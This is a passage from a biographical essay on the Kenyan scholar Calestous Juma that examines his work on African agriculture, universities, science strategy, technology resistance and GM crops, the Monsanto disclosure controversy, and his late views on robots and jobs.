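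But the Union had adopted that programme in 2003, well before the book, and Juma thought rising food prices and the Arab uprisings had made leaders feel the urgency. The book may have strengthened a policy they already had reasons to pursue. Its central prediction cannot be judged yet, since Juma was looking as far ahead as 2050. According to Devex's *African countries adopt new 10-year agriculture strategy*, African leaders agreed in January 2025 to raise farm output by 45 per cent by 2035.

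### Universities for local problems

Juma's proposals for farming depended on graduates whom most African universities were not producing. The first universities after independence had mainly trained civil servants. In *Reinventing African Universities* (2006), Juma called for "developmental universities" that would work within their communities and help to start businesses, and he described four examples.

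EARTH University in Costa Rica teaches agriculture through practical work, and its students run small businesses with a US$3,000 loan from the university. At Ghana's University for Development Studies, founded in 1992 in the country's poor north, students spend eight weeks living in a rural community, where they draw up a development plan and help to carry it out. A South Korean steel company created Pohang University of Science and Technology because it wanted better engineers. After the genocide, Rwanda's government turned a military barracks into the Kigali Institute of Science, Technology and Management, which opened in 1997.

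Juma proposed that existing African universities serve their own regions, so that a university in a city would work on that city's problems. He wanted technical institutes to raise their academic level without giving up their practical work. He also wanted governments to use applications for new universities to influence what those universities taught and where they were built.

By the time Mićo Tatalović interviewed him about *The New Harvest*, Juma had come to think that founding universities was much easier than reforming them. In many African countries the law assigned research to national institutes, whose scientists did not teach, while university lecturers did no research. Ministers and researchers had reasons to keep this arrangement. Juma preferred the model of the telecommunications universities in Egypt, Ghana and Kenya, which belonged to ministries and worked with the industry.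 He was not worried about a shortage of qualified staff. He said Kenya had very few patent lawyers when it opened its patent office but later supplied them to other countries.

Juma chose these examples because they had succeeded, so they cannot show how often such universities fail. They also depended on unusual sponsors, such as a rich steel company or the foreign donors who helped found EARTH. The Kigali institute remained separate only until 2013, when Rwanda merged it into a single national university. Juma's own career suggests a further disadvantage of universities that belong to ministries. He founded ACTS outside the government so that somebody could question what ministries did, and lecturers employed by a ministry may find that difficult.

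### Phone numbers on goats

Juma liked to begin lectures with a picture of thin goats in the Somali bush, each with a telephone number painted on its ribs. In a 2015 lecture quoted by WGBH, he explained that a buyer who likes a goat sends the owner money by mobile phone and then collects the animal, and that anyone who finds a lost goat can call the number. The herders did not need a landline or a bank branch, and the example shows what Juma meant by leapfrogging, which is adopting a newer technology without first building the older one.

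Juma's best example was mobile money, which he called an African invention that responded to poor banking services. Emmanuel Akyeampong, a Harvard historian, remembered him as one of the first to ask how Kenyans could use their phones for banking. Kenyans made M-Pesa, the best-known service, a success after 2007, but the British company Vodafone had developed it with British government aid, and there is no sign that Juma helped design it.

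The usual objection is that new devices cannot replace roads, power and factories. Someone who buys a goat by phone still needs a road to fetch it and electricity to charge the phone. Phones spread quickly because a few masts can serve thousands of people, whereas a road has to reach every village that uses it. A country can also import millions of phones without learning to make them.

When Tatalović raised the danger of promoting innovation before the basics were in place, Juma answered that people need innovation to meet basic needs and infrastructure to innovate. He cited a Zimbabwean scientist who developed a DNA test for salmonella in the 1980s but could not bring it to market, because the institutions that might have supported the work did not exist. Juma took this as a reason to invest more in innovation, but it supports Tatalović's objection equally well, because the invention came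 before the institutions it needed. In practice, Juma's position was close to that of his critics. The 2005 task force had called infrastructure a necessary condition for technology, and *The New Harvest* included a chapter on it.

Recent figures suggest that leapfrogging works better for using technologies than for making them. According to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Background report on achieving progress towards the fulfilment of the 2030 Agenda* (2026), solar power supplied more than a tenth of the electricity in thirteen African countries in 2025. Africa imported about 60 per cent more solar capacity that year than in 2024, but most of the equipment and project designers came from abroad. Manufacturing made up only 10.6 per cent of the continent's output in 2024. Even with phones the leap is incomplete, since fewer than 36 per cent of Africans, and fewer than 21 per cent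 of those in rural areas, used the internet in 2025.

### The ten-year science strategy

In 2012 Juma and Serageldin began co-chairing a second African Union panel, on science, technology and innovation. Its first task was to review the science plan that African leaders had endorsed in 2006. The plan had produced research networks and a grants programme, but it relied too heavily on foreign money, which tended to pay for short projects. More than half of the continent's research funding came from abroad, and member states had not reached their own target of spending 1 per cent of national income on research.

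The panel then developed a successor, the African Union's *Science, Technology and Innovation Strategy for Africa 2024* (2014), which heads of state adopted in June 2014. It set six priorities, including ending hunger, controlling disease and creating wealth, and rested on four "pillars": research infrastructure, technical skills, entrepreneurship, and laws and policies that favour innovation. Juma listed the panel's main recommendations as infrastructure, higher technical training and entrepreneurship, so the panel clearly influenced it. His personal contribution is less clear, because a working group from about seven African and UN bodies helped draft the strategy.

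When the African Union (2014) adopted the strategy, it called on member states to write it into their national plans but did not require them to. Marcelle, Daniels and Whisgary soon judged the response insufficient and uncoordinated. The Union and UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, reached a similar conclusion in a December 2023 review. Governments had not taken up the strategy as their own, its management was weak and it had no dedicated funding, Research Professional News (2024) reported.

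Some of this criticism applies to the panel as well as to governments. *STISA 2034*, the African Union's successor strategy, summarises the review as finding that the design was technocratic and "rather top-down", and that its designers had not considered carefully enough what states could pay for or manage. The panel itself had identified dependence on foreign money as a central weakness of the earlier plan.

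The science fund that leaders failed to agree on in 2007 was still unfinished in February 2024. The African Union and the African Development Bank had planned a US$300 million fund and asked each country for US$2 million, which the bank would match. Only Botswana and Ghana had committed money by that date, according to Nature's *Science can drive development and unity in Africa* (2024).

The Union reports progress over the decade, including more scientific publications, patents and technology exports, and better national data on research. It credits the strategy with encouraging governments to write their own. But publications and exports might have grown without it. The starting point was also low, and African patent offices still received only 0.6 per cent of the world's applications in 2023.

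Ministers launched the plan for carrying out the new strategy in Ethiopia in February 2026. That month, holders of a research fellowship named after Juma met in Addis Ababa to discuss how to turn African research into products. According to the Science for Africa Foundation's *Calestous Juma Fellows call for research and development reforms* (2026), many African countries were still spending only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of national income on research.

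## Why people resist new technologies, and the last years

Juma spent sixteen years on *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a book about why people oppose technologies that later generations take for granted. He launched it on 6 July 2016 in Montreal, at a conference of the International Joseph Schumpeter Society. He started from Schumpeter's theory and asked how people fight back when a new product threatens the business they depend on. He used nine cases spanning nearly six hundred years: coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, GM crops and a genetically modified salmon.

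In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, a July 2016 interview in The Conversation, Juma said that people resist new technologies because they fear losing income, identity, power or their view of the world, not out of ignorance or simply because the technologies are new. Opposition grows when people expect a few to benefit while many share the risks, and when they expect the harm to come before the benefits. According to the Belfer Center's summary of *Innovation and Its Enemies*, disputes over technology are therefore likely to be fiercer in very unequal societies.

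Opponents of new technologies often talk about health, morals or the environment. Juma accepted that such worries could be sincere, but thought that economic interests often lay behind them. *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016), Harvard's announcement of the book, describes the four kinds of objection he identified. Some people feel disgust at unfamiliar things, especially foods, and some have a vested interest in the older product. Others have intellectual objections, for instance to interfering with nature. The fourth kind is psychological, such as the common tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

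### Margarine and the dairy industry

A French chemist invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, and it reached the United States in the 1870s. Dairy farmers stood to lose customers to it. According to *Change's Challengers*, Alex Trembath's review of Juma's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the farmers had been poorly organised until then and built up their lobby to fight margarine.

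The dairy lobby's first complaint was about fraud, and it had some basis. FEE, an American free-market foundation with no sympathy for the lobby, reports that European manufacturers usually sold margarine as ordinary butter and that some American butter producers did the same. The lobby feared that European countries would respond by banning American butter. In 1877 New York and Maryland passed the first laws requiring sellers to label margarine.

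Opponents called margarine "bull butter" and said it caused sterility, baldness and stunted growth. New York's dairy commission denounced the "bogus butter business" as a swindle, according to the blog Minor Thoughts, and Mark Twain joined in. The rumours helped the farmers because legislatures could hardly ban margarine for being cheap but could act against it if voters believed it was poisonous or sold dishonestly.

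Congress then passed a law on 2 August 1886 that taxed margarine at two cents a pound, enough to make it more expensive than butter, according to Science History Institute's *Stomping the Margarine*. Manufacturers also had to buy expensive licences, and National Geographic lists six states, including Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, that banned margarine altogether. Adam Thierer notes in Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016) that five states required sellers to dye butter substitutes pink. Unlike a label, the dye put buyers off without informing them about the product.

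The pressure lasted well into the twentieth century. Another review, the Cato Institute's *Innovation and Its Enemies*, retells Juma's account of how the dairy industry pressed the president of Iowa State College to suppress a pamphlet on margarine's safety, co-written by Theodore Schultz, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Congress did not repeal the federal tax on margarine until 1950.

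### Perceptions and real losses

In the interview with The Conversation, Juma said that "resistance to new technologies is driven by perceptions, not actual evidence". This fits the rumours about baldness, but not the complaint about fraud or the dairy farmers' well-founded fear of a cheaper competitor. The book is more careful. In a passage that Technology Liberation Front quotes, Juma wrote that "much of the concern" comes from perceived loss, "not necessarily" from concrete evidence of it.

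In Thought Economics' *Why We Embrace and Resist Innovation*, Juma said that the fear of loss is real, and that education cannot remove it and may even make people better at noticing what they stand to lose. In Quartz's *What innovation and technological disruption really means for Africa*, he wrote that Kenyan taxi drivers who attacked Uber drivers faced a "real and immediate" loss of livelihood.

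Nobody can have full evidence of what a new technology will do, so both its supporters and its opponents have to rely on forecasts. Some opponents forecast correctly. Juma knew that tractors had replaced horses on American farms, despite proposals to keep a place for horses, so horse breeders were right to worry. Calling such a worry a perception is accurate, but doesn't settle whether it is mistaken.

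Juma had learned this while helping to engineer a cooking stove for poor communities, as he recalled in the Belfer Center's *A Lifelong Champion for "Inclusive Innovation"* (2017). When he decided that a clay lining would work better than the prototype's metal cylinder, metalworkers complained that they would lose jobs. He had also designed the stove to give off little smoke, but people who tried early models did not want it because smoke kept mosquitoes away. He redesigned the stove with both clay and metal.

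The metalworkers and the cooks both knew something that the designer did not. The cooks were not necessarily right to prefer the old stove, because smoke from cooking fires damages the lungs, but they were weighing one danger against another. Using metal again would have met the metalworkers' objection. It is unclear from the story how the new design dealt with the mosquitoes.

### Advice to governments, and its critics

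Juma wanted regulators to compare a new product's risks and benefits with those of the products already in use. He thought they too often considered only what might go wrong with the new one. He preferred flexible standards, which officials can revise as they learn more, to rigid laws. He also called for political leaders who would act in time and have scientific advisers available to them, much as he had advised in the 2005 UN report.

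Juma's main remedy was inclusive innovation, designed with and for the people who will use it, including the poor. He suggested training by public institutions, joint ventures between new and established firms, fairer handling of patents, and reserving a technology for products that do not compete with existing ones. He also wanted the public to take part in decisions about risk. He said scientists often assumed that opponents were ignorant, when many opponents were well informed.

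The Australian economist Winton Bates doubted that this would work. Bates (2016) argued that a government that tries to manage change invites interest groups to ask for favours, and that some people will lose when a better product arrives, whatever the policy. He preferred to have an independent public inquiry test each group's claims. He also thought that Juma had ignored a large change in attitudes since the eighteenth century, when western Europe became much more welcoming to innovation.

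Juma replied at length, and Bates added the reply to the review. Juma wrote that technologies had multiplied, but that people's reactions to them had not changed in six centuries because people themselves had not changed. His nine cases are weak support for this, since he chose technologies that had caused controversy. They can show that old and new disputes look alike, but not whether disputes have become rarer.

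Juma argued that a new technology can replace an old one and still include most people. Mobile phones displaced older services in Africa, but cheap handsets and prepaid calls made them affordable for the poor. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, companies such as DuPont helped research substitutes. He conceded that inclusion is sometimes impossible, as it was for horses.

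These examples are favourable because few Africans had landlines, so mobile phones had few private competitors to ruin, and DuPont could sell the new chemicals in place of the old. A metalworker or a taxi driver has less to fall back on. Thierer, who admired the book and expected it to be the year's best on innovation policy, made the related objection that Juma described inclusion so generally that established firms might use it as a veto. Bates, Thierer and the Cato reviewer all favour free markets and would be wary of government management in any case. Trembath, who was more sympathetic to it, thought public scepticism appropriate when innovators do not consult the people affected.

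### The case for GM crops

Juma took part in two of the disputes that the book covers. On 23 June 2011, he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His written statement, Juma (2011), *Agricultural Biotechnology*, began with Robert Louis Stevenson's complaint that electric street lighting was fit only for murders and lunatic asylums. Juma thought that opponents of GM crops were making a similar mistake, and that farmers in poor countries would suffer as a result.

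He first pointed to how quickly farmers had adopted the crops. The area planted grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 148 million in 2010, when 15.4 million farmers in 29 countries were growing them. More than 90 per cent of these farmers were small producers in developing countries. They had benefited mostly from Bt cotton, which uses a gene from a soil bacterium to make a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Juma credited it with adding US$7 billion to the value of Indian farming between 2002 and 2009, halving insecticide use and helping to double yields.

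Juma cited a European Commission review of more than 130 research projects, which found that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. He also expected crops with more vitamins to reduce malnutrition. In Africa, only South Africa, Egypt and Burkina Faso grew GM crops at the time, but he thought latecomers could leapfrog by starting with improved, second-generation seed.

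Juma asked Congress to leave regulation to the scientists just after the House voted to stop the Food and Drug Administration from completing its review of a salmon modified to grow faster. He said the principle mattered more than the fish, because other countries took the American system as a model. The agency approved the salmon in 2015.

The case for safety has held up better than some of the economic examples. Burkina Faso, which Juma praised for the fastest adoption in the world, began to give up Bt cotton in 2016 because its fibres were too short and sold for less. In India, a major cotton pest evolved resistance, and fertiliser and irrigation had also contributed to the earlier rise in yields. Juma presented GM crops as an answer to hunger, but his best evidence of benefits to small farmers came from cotton, which can raise a family's income without adding to the food supply.

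### Monsanto's invitation

In August 2013, Eric Sachs of Monsanto, the American company that dominated the market for GM seed, wrote to Juma and eight other academics. In the emails, *Invitation to Author a Policy Brief* (Beachy and Sachs, 2013), he proposed a series of seven papers of four to six pages each. He had chosen the topics for their influence on public policy, regulation and consumers' acceptance of GM crops, and he wanted each paper to end with a call to action.

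Sachs suggested that Juma write on "Consequences of Rejecting GM Crops" and supplied an outline covering the reasons for opposition and the effects of rejection on yields, household income, food security, pesticide use and biodiversity. He told the authors that they were free to approach their topics in their own way. A public relations firm, CMA Consulting, would manage production and turn the papers into newspaper articles, blog posts and speaking engagements. Sachs would "step aside" so as not to compromise the project.

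On 9 December 2014, the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports biotechnology, published Juma's *Global Risks of Rejecting Agricultural Biotechnology* (Juma 2014). He urged African governments to consider whether they were regulating GM crops too heavily, and blamed much of the strictness on the biosafety protocol, whose early negotiations he had helped to organise. He said the protocol allowed public perceptions alone to trigger a ban, which is an overstatement. The protocol requires a scientific assessment of the risks, though it lets a government refuse an import while the science is uncertain.

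The article mentioned Monsanto once, as a partner in a project to develop drought-tolerant maize, but did not disclose that the company had proposed the topic, a title and an outline. US Right to Know, a campaigning group with funding from an organic consumers' association, obtained the emails through public records requests. The Boston Globe first reported Juma's part on 1 October 2015, in Krantz (2015), *Harvard professor failed to disclose connection*. In the full text, Monsanto summarised what the paper "could" say. Another version of Krantz's story has "should", but the emails support the milder "could".

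Juma told Krantz that Monsanto had not paid him and that he had not changed his views for the company. He had treated the invitation like one to speak at a conference. "It's not that I was trying to hide anything," he said, though he granted that "it may have been bad judgment on my part". His written answer, Juma (2015), *Statement on Agricultural Biotechnology*, does not mention Monsanto. In it he explained that the article drew on *The New Harvest* and on his July 2014 testimony to Congress. He had long believed that for Africa the risks of refusing GM crops were greater than those of adopting them. He added that he had served as a trustee of institutions that promote organic farming.

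Harvard accepted that he had not taken money. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Failed To Disclose Connection to Company in Paper* (2015) noted that the university's conflict of interest policy covered only financial conflicts, so it did not apply to an unpaid favour to a company. Mother Jones (2015), which was hostile to the company, found no specific evidence of payments to the professors for such work, but said their articles closely resembled the ones Sachs had planned. Kaskey (2015), in *How Monsanto Mobilized Academics to Pen Articles Supporting GMOs*, reported the defence that disclosure was unnecessary because Monsanto had not paid the authors or written or edited the articles.

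Juma's claim that his views were his own is convincing. Several passages of the 2014 article, including those on second-generation seed, appear almost word for word in his 2011 testimony, given two years before Sachs's email. But readers also need to know why an article was written and who is promoting it. Monsanto wanted Juma's name because he was independent of the company, and an African official who read the article could not tell that Monsanto had asked for it. Not disclosing the request also went against Juma's own advice, since *Innovation and Its Enemies* traced many disputes over technology to distrust of institutions and recommended transparency as a remedy.

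### Robots, artificial intelligence and the African Union's panel

Artificial intelligence was a small part of Juma's work, and most of his comments on it date from his last two years. In the July 2016 interview, he predicted that it would affect every aspect of human life. He noted the warnings of Bill Gates and the astronomer Martin Rees, and said that people should aim to find a new way of living with the technology rather than oppose it. In the book's closing chapter, he asked political leaders to balance the benefits and risks of automation.

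His fullest statement was Juma (2017), *Jobs and Robots*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted on 13 November 2017, a month before his death. He argued that business models, not single technologies, destroy jobs. Musicians in the 1930s lost their jobs to the way businesses used records, not to recording alone. Radio stations broadcast records, and bars and hotels installed jukeboxes, which were cheaper than a band and involved no union. Small bands and minority musicians, however, used records to reach new audiences.

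But Juma thought history was becoming a poor guide. Companies were adopting robots faster than they had adopted recorded music, the effects would spread through global supply chains, and machines were learning new tasks faster than workers could retrain. He called a tax on robots and a universal basic income equally questionable. He instead proposed wider access to new technologies, support for new businesses and more open discussion of poverty and inequality. This was weak advice for the problem he had described, because a worker who cannot retrain quickly enough is unlikely to benefit soon from a policy for new businesses.

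By 2017 Juma was also co-chairing the African Union's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, according to his byline in Quartz. The panel's first reports came out in 2018, after his death, and covered drones for farming, small local electricity grids, and gene drives (a way of spreading a chosen gene through a wild population, which might be used against malaria-carrying mosquitoes). The African Union adopted its continental AI strategy in July 2024. There is little reason to treat the strategy as a continuation of Juma's work, since none of those first reports was about AI and other people had led the panel for more than six years by then.

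### Honours and death

In 1993 the UN Environment Programme put Juma on its Global 500 list for his work on biotechnology, biodiversity and the transfer of technology to Africa. The Missouri Botanical Garden gave him its Henry Shaw Medal in 2001 for contributions to botany and conservation. In 2006 Kenya's president made him an Elder of the Order of the Burning Spear. According to the CV attached to his 2011 testimony, this was for helping governments solve diplomatic problems.

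Scientific academies elected Juma fairly late in his career. TWAS, an academy for science in developing countries, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2005, and the Royal Society followed in 2006. These academies mostly elect people who have made discoveries in natural science, so choosing a policy scholar was unusual. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering also made him an honorary fellow.

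In June 2017 he received the Breakthrough Paradigm Award from the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. The institute cited *The New Harvest* and his work on biotechnology and innovation. It shared his support for GM crops, and Trembath, who had reviewed his book warmly that winter, was on its staff.

Juma was still writing that summer and was working on an autobiography. He died on 15 December 2017, aged 64. According to The Boston Globe, he died of cancer at his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, though some accounts say he died in Boston. His family arranged a requiem Mass in Nairobi and his burial in Port Victoria.

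ACTS has since held lectures in his name. In 2021 the Gates Foundation set up the Calestous Juma Science Leadership Fellowship to support scientists in Africa. Its fellows met in Addis Ababa in 2026.
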